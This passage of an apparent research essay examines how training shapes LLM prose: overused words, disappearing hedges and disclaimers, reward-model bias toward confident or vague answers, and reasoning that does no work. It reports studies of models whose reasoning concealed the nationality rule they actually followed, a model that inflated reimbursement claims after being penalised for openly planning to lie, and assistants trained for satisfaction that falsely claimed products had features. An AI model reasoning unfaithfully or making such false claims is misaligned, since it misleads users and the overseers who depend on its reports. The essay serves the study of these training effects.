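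These words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, which suggests that ChatGPT didn't simply learn from text full of them. They also weren't especially common in any of the national varieties of English that Juzek and Ward checked. This counts against a popular theory that "delve" came from the English of the workers who rated the model's answers, such as Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward couldn't examine the example conversations that OpenAI had trained the model on, so those remain a possible source.

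They next compared the base version of Meta's Llama 2 with the chat version, which was trained further on example answers and human feedback. They measured how well each version predicted abstracts by humans and by ChatGPT, with lower scores meaning better predictions. The base version predicted ChatGPT's abstracts slightly worse than the human ones (1.633 against 1.616), while the chat version predicted them much better (0.886 against 1.051). The later training is therefore a likely source of the style. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of example answers from that of human feedback, and the difference could reflect features of ChatGPT's prose other than the 21 words.

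Finally, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between paired abstracts, one with the words and one without. Participants showed no significant preference overall. They disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence and slightly preferred the other abstracts with the words, though not significantly. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. They also think the design biased the results against the words, because ChatGPT had to force them into abstracts where they didn't always fit.

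Their follow-up avoided this problem. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 and compared the continuations. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base version to 124.9 in the chat version, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. The size of some of these increases is uncertain, since 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the whole sample. But of 32 words that earlier research had linked to AI writing, 28 were more common in the chat version.

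They then had Llama write hundreds of abstracts from the same keywords and, for each topic, paired one full of these words with one of similar length that had few. They removed abstracts with notorious words such as "delve" beforehand. They recruited 400 people in African and Asian countries, where companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 choices after discarding careless ones. Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. When that abstract contained "nuanced", they chose it only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because the word stood out.

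In the standard reward model, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of only about 0.1, spread over all the words that distinguish the two abstracts. A steady bonus that small could still add up over many updates, as a small bonus for a phrase does in a GRPO group. But the preference may not be real. Juzek and Ward's main test treats the 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them and there were only 30 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the preference rate differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is with one half. For that comparison, I get a z-score of about 1.5 (p ≈ 0.13) from the published figures, which is not significant.

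Juzek and Ward are cautious about the mechanism. They note that the word-heavy abstracts might also have differed in sentence structure or other aspects of style. Even if raters do like these words, it could be because of their age or dialect, or because hurried people treat certain words as a sign of quality. All of these would be forms of scorer bias.

A word can also gain reward without any rater liking it. A reward model learns from choices between whole responses, so it has its own credit assignment problem. If better answers happen to contain "underscore" more often, the model may learn to reward the word. An experiment that holds quality roughly equal, as this one tried to, can't detect this effect.

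### Words that separate models share

Llama 3.2 learned from human feedback through direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response in a pair relative to the other, without a separate reward model. DPO also gives every token in a response the same credit, so Juzek and Ward's findings are compatible with several causes of overuse. Juzek and Ward consider feedback the most plausible cause, partly because they knew of no evidence that imitating example answers leads to overuse.

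*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to "pick a word", most of them eight times. "Serendipity" made up 46% of the answers. When asked to name a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time. Chance can't easily explain such agreement. Neither can ordinary usage, since "serendipity" ranked 113th when the 122 words the models gave were ordered by how common they are in ordinary usage.

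Using saved versions from each training stage of three families of open models, Parikh found that the largest shift towards the common choices came from imitating example answers, and that later stages changed little. This is evidence against reinforcement learning as the main source of these shared preferences, however it assigns credit. But the finding may not apply to words that models overuse in essays, because picking a word on request is a different task. And if the example answers include earlier models' outputs, as OpenAI's did, a habit could have started in another model's reinforcement learning and spread by imitation.

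Word lists from different methods overlap. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared human and AI continuations of texts, and its English list includes "align", "crucial" and "potential", which earlier researchers had also flagged. It is less clear which habits persist in the latest models. Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence on eight developers' models up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest releases. Most published studies tested older models, and the user accounts that Wu and colleagues collected included both persistent complaints and praise for clearer prose. They recommend counting how often a pattern appears and, separately, how often readers judge it unnecessary in context.

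### The same credit with two different rewards

If response-level credit causes models to repeat themselves, repetition should rise whatever the reward. The story-writing experiments in *Rubric Curriculum RL* allow a rough test of this. Both of its main training methods used Dr. GRPO, so every token in a story got the same credit, but they calculated the score differently.

In the first method, a grading model scored each story against a fixed list of criteria. In the second, a frozen copy of the starting model compared pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward was the weighted share of comparisons it won. Training began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, and the newest always counted for half the reward.

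The first method made the model repeat itself more, while the second reduced repetition by about a third, so response-level credit doesn't always increase repetition. It may still have contributed to the increase under the first method, but this is untested because neither method was compared with a version that used token-level credit.

The first method also made the model more predictable, reducing its entropy to 73% of the starting value, compared with 93% for the second. Both methods clipped updates in the same way, so clipping alone can't explain the difference. A scorer that overlooks repetition is a more likely cause, and some stories from the first method contained strings of junk characters. The schedule of criteria could also have mattered, but only the two complete methods have repetition scores.

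### Removing phrases one token at a time

Another approach is to remove the phrases and see whether the writing suffers. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) first identified each model's favourites by having it write 2,000 pieces of fiction and dividing the frequency of each word or short phrase by its frequency in human writing. Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,500 times as often as people do, and "heart", "hammered" and "ribs" in combination, ignoring small words in between, about 1,200 times as often. The lists were similar within a model family but differed between families.

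Their first tool works while the model writes. When a banned phrase appears, the tool goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. The reduction is adjustable, so the model can still use a banned phrase when nothing else fits. If a user asks for an essay on tapestries, the model might give "tapestry" a probability of 99% and the best alternative 0.05%. After a hundredfold cut, "tapestry" is still far more likely than any alternative, and the tool allows it.

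This is close to the test of banning a phrase and letting the model write the rest again. The tool removed every banned phrase, and a grading model scored the writing slightly higher than before. By that grader's standards, the phrases as a group were no better than what the model would otherwise have written. They may have scored differently under the reward used in Gemma's own training. The tool also cuts writing speed by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list, so Paech and colleagues then trained the model to avoid the phrases.

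Each training example stops just before a banned phrase would begin. For a story that has reached "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the preferred ones include "Nadia" and "Freya". Training raises the raw scores of the alternatives until they exceed that of the rejected token by a set margin, and then stops pushing. Separate penalties discourage large changes to these scores and, more strictly, any change to the scores of other tokens. Paech and colleagues call this final token preference optimization (FTPO). They compared it with DPO on the same single-token examples, using lists of 2,000 to 8,000 phrases:

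| Gemma 3 12B | Fewer banned phrases | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety of vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | n/a | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO removed most of the phrases with little loss of quality, but both quality scores came from AI graders. Paech and colleagues call for human raters to repeat the test. Accuracy on a general knowledge exam fell from 59.0% to 55.9% with the shortest list but did not fall with the longest. Llama 3.3 70B was easier to damage, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer, and banned phrases fell by 66%.

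These results show that a developer can remove stock phrases by acting on single tokens, but they don't show that dividing an ordinary reward more finely among tokens would do the same. FTPO doesn't estimate how much each token contributed to a reward, because the list of banned phrases determines in advance which token is wrong. Targeting single tokens also wasn't enough to protect quality, since DPO acted on the same tokens and made the writing much worse. Paech and colleagues attribute FTPO's advantage mainly to its limits on how far training can move the model's token scores.

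## Evidence from hedges and disclaimers

"Goblin" and "delve" became more common during training. Cautious phrases are a useful contrast, because many scorers mark them down and some have become rarer. People use "hedging" for at least four different things:

| Kind of text | Example | How to recognise it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated statement of uncertainty | "I'm about 70% sure it's Nouakchott" | Answers with this label are right about 70% of the time |
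| Formulaic hedge | "I might be wrong, but..." | It appears about as often with right answers as with wrong ones |
| Safety disclaimer | "I am an AI and not qualified to give medical advice" | It is about the model's role, not the chance that this answer is right |
| Vague wording | "Studies suggest it may help in some cases" | The claim is too loose for a reader to check |

We need many responses to tell whether a model's "I'm not sure" is informative or formulaic. It is informative if the model writes it mostly when its answer is wrong, and formulaic if the model writes it just as often when its answer is right.

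### Reward models mark down uncertainty

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model to score short replies to questions about capital cities, varying how the replies began. Plain replies averaged 4.03 points, replies that stressed certainty averaged 0.82, and hedged replies averaged −1.86. In the standard reward model, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged replies corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a judge prefers the plain one.

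The preference data behind this reward model is much less one-sided. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that judges rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. These figures aren't directly comparable with the reward model's result, because the texts in the data differed in many ways besides hedging. Still, the reward model seems to have learned a heavy penalty for hedges from judges who only mildly disliked them.

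A reward model can reasonably penalize a needless hedge on a correct answer, since it wastes the reader's time. Penalizing a hedge on a wrong answer is better evidence of bias, because that hedge is a useful warning. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...", with the same answer after each. A good scorer should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. All five reward models they tested, including some of the best available, scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. The models' accuracy at picking the correct answer also fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was the hedged one.

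Confidence scores have a similar effect. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of each response and added a random confidence score to the end of each, from 0 to 3 in one and from 7 to 10 in the other. Reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the response was good or bad.

These are edited-pair tests, so they show that the uncertain wording itself lowers the score. Assigning credit more finely wouldn't remove that penalty, so the repair has to be in the scorer. Fein and colleagues averaged each reward model's internal states over hedged answers and over direct ones, then removed the direction in which the two averages differed. This reduced the bias in all five models and left their average accuracy on a general benchmark at 70.1%. The repaired models still preferred direct answers when they could judge the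 question correctly, but preferred hedged answers when they got it wrong.

### Scorers that ignore or reward hedging

A program that checks only the final answer ignores hedges, so it doesn't steadily train a model to drop a hedge that comes after the answer. An honest hedge should accompany wrong answers and share their low reward, but the increases and decreases in its probability cancel on average, as they do for "I hope this helps". A hedge that comes before the reasoning may change it, and earn or lose credit as a result.

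Hedging can also pay. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to write image captions, using a judge that compares the claims in them. A caption full of "possibly" and "appears" could game such a judge, so the method multiplies the reward by

$$e^{-0.1\,\max(0,\; n - n_{\text{free}})}$$

where n is the number of hedges and n_free is an allowance that grows with the caption's length. One hedge above the allowance leaves 90.5% of the reward, and five leave 60.7%. The penalty is a precaution, so it doesn't tell us how often models exploited the loophole. But it shows how a scorer that is strict about errors could make hedging worthwhile, even where a plain statement would be more useful.

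Developers can instruct a grading model how to treat each kind of hedge. One of the prompts in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a user who resents excessive hedging but considers confident nonsense worse than an honest "I'm not sure". *CARE* (2026) warns against vague criteria such as "unnecessary disclaimers" and recommends naming the pattern, for example unsolicited moral disclaimers unrelated to the task.

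Broader rules can remove useful warnings along with padding. In the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot describes rules under which its grading model penalised disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". Moonshot acknowledges that these phrases can reflect real uncertainty, so the trained model may "occasionally overstate certainty". The report gives no count of hedges before and after training, so this side effect is expected but has not been measured.

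### What training does to stated confidence

Zhou and colleagues compared three related GPT-3 models: one that was only pretrained, one trained to imitate example answers, and one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Only the last used more expressions of certainty than hedges. Reinforcement learning probably caused this, although the models may have differed in other ways.

The loss of hedges matters because people tend to take a plain answer as a confident one. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on plain answers to trivia questions nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that stressed certainty.

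Leng and colleagues found that preference training had a similar effect on numerical confidence. Two models trained only to imitate examples gave a wide range of confidence scores on a commonsense quiz, while their counterparts trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high scores.

To test whether the reward model was responsible, they retrained a reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good responses and low stated confidence on bad ones. Its judgments of responses without a confidence score hardly changed. With the same prompts and algorithm, a language model trained on the new scores stated its confidence more accurately than one trained on the old scores. Only the reward model differed, so this is strong evidence that bias in the original reward model contributed to the overconfidence. On grade-school mathematics, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 6.44 points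 smaller than after standard PPO, and accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

A second repair leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here r̂ is the score of the response with its confidence statement removed, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If a response scores one point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points and stating 20% takes away 0.6. If it scores one point below average, the signs reverse.

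This also improved calibration in the experiments, but the incentive isn't ideal. The adjustment is proportional to s − 0.5, so the model does best by stating 100% whenever it can expect an above-average score and 0% otherwise. A developer could instead penalise the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is right 70% of the time would then do best by stating 70%.

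A reward model's bias doesn't always carry over to the model it trains. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with one of the reward models that had preferred direct wrong answers. The Llama model's stated confidence did not change. It had already been trained as a chat assistant, and a penalty for drifting from its starting point limited further change, so it may have had little room to become more confident.

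When Lamparth and colleagues added a penalty for length, confidence did rise. They ran each setting four times:

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging. The strongest penalty subtracted 0.08 points per token, so a response would lose about 0.7 points for including "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", in addition to whatever the reward model took off. They didn't test whether lost hedges caused the rise in confidence, but the experiment gives developers who penalise length to reduce padding a reason to check for overconfidence. It is also evidence that shared credit alone isn't enough to cause the rise, because both settings used the same GRPO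 credit and the model's confidence changed only in the one with the penalty.

### Vague wording

Reward models give lower scores to responses containing "I'm not sure" but often give higher scores to vague ones. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), using the double rewriting method that Reber and colleagues developed. One of their examples contrasts the specific claim that exercise "reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk" with a list of broad claims about weight, health and well-being.

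They made 100 pairs for each of five features, had three people judge each pair, and compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models. On vagueness and jargon, the reward models' choices differed from the majority's more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The reward models chose the vaguer and more technical versions much more often than people did. Language models acting as judges also chose the vaguer version more often than people did.

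Longer versions won about 60% of the time, but this preference may depend on when the reward model was trained. Fein and colleagues found that an older model favoured wordy correct answers, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes so heavily that they preferred a short wrong answer. The researchers suggest that developers had overcorrected for the old bias. A disclaimer that once raised a response's score by adding length might therefore lower it today.

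Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in the reward models' training data. When only one of two responses used jargon, human judges had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. As with hedges, the reward models turned a slight imbalance into a strong preference. To correct this, the researchers added training pairs in which a response with the unwanted feature lost. The models' disagreement with people then fell by 22.8% for vagueness and 17.1% for jargon, and their performance on a general benchmark barely changed.

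*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* covers what reward models prefer. *Machine Bullshit*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), covers what happens to a model's writing when training aims at user satisfaction. They compared Llama models before and after such training on three sets of prompts, and had another language model look for weasel words (such as "many experts say") and empty rhetoric (fluent language with no substance):

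| Prompts | Rise in weasel words | Rise in empty rhetoric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping advice | 26.8% | 39.8% |
| Various assistant roles | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| Political topics | 9.8% | 6.1% |

In some of the shopping scenarios, the assistant had no information about the feature the customer wanted. Before training, one of the models acknowledged this 62.3% of the time. Afterwards it did so 9.7% of the time, and the share of responses claiming the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Training for satisfaction therefore replaced admissions of ignorance with favourable claims, some of them vague, rather than making the model more or less cautious overall.

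The counts of weasel words are less reliable than this result. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label such language, the labelers agreed little more than chance would predict, although the automatic judge matched the majority label 70% to 90% of the time. The researchers also didn't remove the weasel words and score the responses again, so the experiment can't show whether the words raised the ratings or merely accompanied claims that did. On average, credit for words that only accompanied a good rating should cancel out. Scorer bias is the more likely explanation, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that vagueness itself can raise a score. However, nobody has yet tested this explanation with the same scorer and the same model.

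### How disclaimers arrived

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), an early study of what later training changes in a language model, suggests that imitation is enough to produce disclaimers. The researchers took responses from chat models and checked how highly each model's original version ranked the token at each position. In their main comparison, the token was the original version's first choice 77.7% of the time. Only 5–7% of tokens fell outside its top three in the three pairs of models they compared. Many of these tokens belonged to greetings, transitions, refusals and safety disclaimers.

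One of the chat models had learned from human feedback, while the other two had only imitated example answers. All three had similar shares of shifted tokens, and similar words shifted most often, including "However" and "cannot". Lin and colleagues also got models without chat training to answer like assistants by putting as few as three examples in the prompt. They had written these examples to end with safety disclaimers.

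A model can therefore learn disclaimers by copying examples, without undergoing reinforcement learning itself. But Lin and colleagues note that developers often collect examples from models such as GPT-4, so reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the examples may still have shaped the disclaimers.

### How medical disclaimers declined

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 the same 500 medical questions, three times each, and counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional. The average rate of these disclaimers fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. If training tended to accumulate every phrase that appears in rewarded responses, disclaimers should have become more common.

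The yearly averages cover different sets of models, and the one for 2022 rests on GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. Comparing models from the same company is more informative:

| Company | Earlier model | Rate | 2025 model | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% | GPT-4.5 | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 7.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% |
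| xAI | Grok Beta | 6% | Grok 3 | 0% |

The results for medical images are less clear. Sharma and colleagues report that the share of responses with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but their rates for the four 2025 models average about 10%, because Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to 68.8% of its responses to chest X-rays. OpenAI's rates fell quickly. Over six months in 2024, three successive versions of GPT-4o added disclaimers to 11.7%, 1.7% and 0% of their responses to mammograms.

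Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, so models may have replaced one kind of caution with another. They also used the companies' programming interfaces, and the consumer apps may behave differently.

This decline is strong evidence against the idea that rewarding whole responses inevitably makes disclaimers accumulate. It is weaker evidence against chance, which can make a phrase rarer as easily as more common. If each company's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all four would fall one time in 16. The companies aren't fully independent, since they face similar customers and competitors, so a shared decline is more likely than that.

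Clipping explains the decline less well, at least for disclaimers that were already almost universal. Clipping should preserve such common behavior, but the share of answers about test results that included a disclaimer fell from 99% with Gemini 1.5 Flash to zero with Gemini 2.0 Flash. However, a new model doesn't simply continue the previous one's training. It may start from new text and new examples, which could remove behavior that clipping had reinforced in the old model.

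The companies haven't publicly explained why disclaimer rates fell. They may have removed disclaimers from the training examples, penalised them during reinforcement learning, or both. The early pattern looks more like a policy than an accident, because GPT-3.5 Turbo added disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety.

### Which hedges come from examples and which from the scorer

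The evidence ties safety disclaimers mainly to examples, since models that had only imitated examples picked up the same cautious vocabulary as one trained on feedback. Scorer bias is the best-supported explanation for vague wording. The same bias, working in the other direction, explains much of the loss of calibrated uncertainty. The evidence is strongest for this last effect because Leng and colleagues changed the scorer and saw the model's stated confidence change.

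Neither explanation fits formulaic hedges well. Most of the reward models in these studies penalise them, so a preference for hedging is unlikely to keep them in chat responses, except under graders that are unusually strict about errors. Zhou and colleagues found that models used more hedges than expressions of certainty even before any training on examples, which suggests that the hedges come from the ordinary text that models first learn from. Chance could preserve or amplify a hedge if it doesn't affect the score, but none of these studies repeated the training from different random seeds to see whether the same hedges became more common each time.

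## Evidence from reasoning that does no work

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and training often scores only the answer. This makes it easier to check whether the reasoning contributed to the reward, because an experimenter can remove some or all of it and see whether the answer changes.

### Reasoning as a leftover

In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph (2025) argued that much of this text is left over from training, like a vestigial organ. On this view, a pattern of reasoning becomes more common if it coincides with high reward, whether or not the model uses it to reach the answer. The model may later learn to find the answer without writing anything down, but training then gives it no particular incentive to drop the text.

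Biddulph's main example comes from *Do models say what they learn* (Arditi and colleagues, 2025). They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model assess fictional loan applicants, first giving its reasoning and then writing "approve" or "reject". They trained it with GRPO, rewarding it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. After about 150 steps, it followed this rule 99.5% of the time, but its reasoning cited other grounds and never gave nationality as a factor. For two 65-year-olds with the same income and the same $1,090 deficit, it described the deficit as minor for the Canadian and as a high risk for the American.

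Biddulph predicted that the trained model would no longer need its reasoning. Arditi tested this by forcing the response to begin with the recommendation:

| Condition | Agreement with the rewarded rule |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning first | 99.5% |
| Immediate answer, original instructions | 73.6% |
| Immediate answer, instructions that ask only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

Biddulph concluded that the model can usually apply the rule without writing out its reasoning, and attributed the drop to unfamiliarity, since the model had always reasoned first in training. The gain from changing the instructions supports this explanation, but it closes less than a third of the gap. Random guesses would match the rule half the time, so a model that applied the rule to 63% of applicants and guessed for the rest would also score 81.3%. The reasoning may therefore still have helped the model apply the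 rule.

Another test supports the same conclusion. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the reasoning and had the model write a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, whereas nearly all should have flipped if the model had ignored its reasoning. When the model could add to the reasoning first, 75% stayed the same. When they deleted the second half of the reasoning and had the model write its own ending, only 37% stayed the same.

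The model therefore relies on its reasoning when it is present, though it can often manage without it. This reliance is less surprising given that the reasoning often ends with a near-verdict such as "likely to repay the loan on time". A commenter on Biddulph's post described a clearer case of unneeded reasoning. A model had learned to inflate reimbursement claims in training that also penalised it for openly planning to lie, and it kept inflating them when the commenter deleted all its reasoning.

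### Correlation and effect

Biddulph distinguishes text that merely correlated with reward from text that caused it. This distinction disappears for a single token given the text before it, because the choice of token is then random. If responses that continue with "stable employment" score higher on average than responses that continue differently from the same point, the phrase caused the difference by affecting what the model wrote next.

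A phrase can still correlate with reward across whole responses because of the reasoning that came before it. But as with "I hope this helps", that correlation doesn't, on average, cause training to make the phrase more or less likely.

The argument works better as a claim about the model's training history. Suppose that early in training, the model approves a Canadian 70% of the time after writing "stable employment" and 50% of the time otherwise. The phrase raises the average reward by 0.2, so training makes it more common. Later the model approves 99% of Canadians whatever it writes. The phrase no longer affects the reward, so it stays as a leftover from when it was useful.

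Arditi and colleagues also trained the model on other rules, based on attributes such as education, gender and net income. Before each run, they measured the correlation between using the attribute in the reasoning and giving the rewarded answer. Training tended to make the model use the attribute more when the correlation was positive and less when it was negative, though the shifts were modest.

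Biddulph takes this as evidence that correlation is enough, but we would also expect it if training reinforced text for its effect. One rule was to approve only applicants who spend more than they earn. A model that mentions net income will usually reject these applicants and lose the reward, while a model that writes about an applicant's master's degree instead is more likely to approve. Biddulph says such reasoning doesn't help the model, but it raises the expected score compared with what the model would otherwise have written, so it deserves credit under the definition used here. The measured correlations also pool different applicants, so they may partly reflect which applications prompt the model to mention an attribute.

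### Putting a price on length

A commenter doubted that useless reasoning would survive if training rewarded only outcomes, penalised length heavily and used inputs like those in the test. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably remove it, but advised against one because the model might learn to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. In the loan task, Biddulph expected a penalty to leave no reasoning. Without a penalty, the reasoning gives at least an unreliable record of what the model used to consider.

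The objection is sound, because a penalty turns the credit for useless text from zero to negative. The loan model's reasoning was about 300 tokens long, and skipping it would at first have lowered the reward by about 0.18 points (from 99.5% to 81.3%). A penalty of more than 0.0006 points per token would therefore have made skipping it worthwhile. Dividing credit by length, as the original GRPO does, would not have the same effect because, among failed responses, it favours longer ones.

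Larger experiments suggest that pressure to shorten responses can remove a lot of text with little loss of accuracy, though not always. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, trained models with a penalty on low-confidence stretches of correct but overlong responses. Across four mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average response fell from 6,252 tokens to 2,313, while its accuracy rose from 61.9% to 68.3%. Some of that gain may come from the test's 8,192-token limit, since the original model averaged 7,737 tokens on the hardest benchmark and must often have been cut off. A 0.6-billion-parameter model shortened its responses by a similar proportion, but its accuracy fell from 40.7% to 36.3%.

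A length penalty doesn't guarantee efficient writing. In *The unintelligibility is ours* (2026), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn examined the clipped notes of DeepSeek V3.2, a model trained with such a penalty. On puzzles about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", but each abbreviation takes two tokens and each full word takes one. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and would have taken 89 with the words written out. 1a3orn attributes the shorthand to the model imitating the hurried notes of people solving problems. Some models' reasoning also contains wrong Chinese characters that sound like the right ones, a typical mistake when typing on a phonetic keyboard.

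### Whether "Wait" does anything

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "Wait" or "Hmm" and then check their work. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, barred models from writing such words and let them continue some other way. This is the barring test for earned credit, applied to a whole class of words at once. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, three models trained with reinforcement learning did as follows:

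| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, words barred | Tokens, normal | Tokens, words barred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 66.7% | 68.0% | 15,240 | 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 59.3% | 62.7% | 16,257 | 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.7% | 64.4% | 14,987 | 12,930 |

With so few problems, changes of two or three points could easily be chance, so the words as a group added roughly nothing to the scores here. The barred words included not only "Wait" but also "but", "however", "check", "maybe" and "now", yet the models kept checking their work without them. In one example, Qwen3-32B normally derived the same algebra five times, but with the words barred it discarded a false root, verified its solution once and stopped.

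The result doesn't hold everywhere. The score of Kimi-VL, an image-reasoning model, fell from 34.8% to 27.5% on one benchmark as its responses became 60% shorter. Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues say that models trained by imitation depend on the words more than models trained with reinforcement learning do. But the models trained by imitation were also smaller, with 4 to 14 billion parameters against 32 billion, so size might explain the difference. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) also warns that barring every such word can disrupt the reasoning and reduce accuracy.

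An average near zero can come from a mix of useful and wasteful cases. Zeng and colleagues followed "Wait" through a single solution. At token 54, it led the model to discover that it had misread something. At token 1,273, it led the model to reopen a step it had already confirmed, which used another 700 tokens. The early "Wait" was more probable than the average token in the response, and the late one was far less probable.

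One solution is weak evidence, but *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a similar pattern. Checks that only reaffirm what the model already worked out tend to start with a word that the model gave a low probability. Blocking "Wait" only when its probability was below a set threshold, which went up to 30%, shortened the responses with minimal effect on performance.

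Training on outcomes does not consistently discourage a late "Wait" that leaves the answer unchanged. It may even make such uses more common, because useful early uses receive credit, and Cheng and colleagues found that uncertain uses of the same token tend to raise one another's probability. If this happens, the wasteful and useful uses should increase together during training, which researchers could check by counting both.

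### Decorative steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested whole steps of reasoning. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, stopped the model there, asked for the final result and measured how much its confidence in its original answer had moved. They then did the same with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too. The score for a step is

$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{changed}}|\big)$$

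where each Δ is the model's confidence with the original step minus its confidence with the altered one. The second term is there because a correct step can look useless when the earlier steps already settle the answer. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On competition mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps by Kimi K2.6 were decorative, and nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B.

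Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from a response and giving the rest back to the model largely preserved accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly damaged it. Zhao and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 of its own shortened solutions. Its accuracy stayed at 88%, and its reasoning went from 732 tokens to 488. (That is a reduction of one third. The paper's text puts it at 66%, which is the share that remained.)

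The test probably underrates some steps. It makes the model answer immediately, but in experiments by Bogdan and colleagues, sentences that make plans or express doubt mattered most when the model could keep reasoning. The test also works by changing numbers, which suits calculations better than sentences like "let me try another approach". The score doesn't distinguish steps that help the model from steps that mislead it, so a misleading step counts as real thinking, although it would have earned negative credit.

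A model could produce a large share of decorative steps for reasons other than shared credit. It may have learned them from textbooks, whose solutions also spell out steps that a good student could skip. Finding out whether shared credit contributes would require scoring the same model's steps before and after reinforcement learning.

### Odd words

The strangest text comes from OpenAI's o3, whose reasoning includes passages like "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". According to 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, "marinade" is 8,344 times as frequent in o3's reasoning about science puzzles as in ordinary text. 1a3orn lists six possible causes, and four of them bear directly on whether the words do any work:

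| Possible cause | Do the words help? | Expected effect of removing or penalising them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new, more efficient language | Yes, they carry meaning | Accuracy falls a lot |
| Filler that gets the model out of a rut | Yes, indirectly | Accuracy falls somewhat |
| By-product of crude credit assignment | No | Little or no change |
| Random drift away from English | No more than English would | No change |

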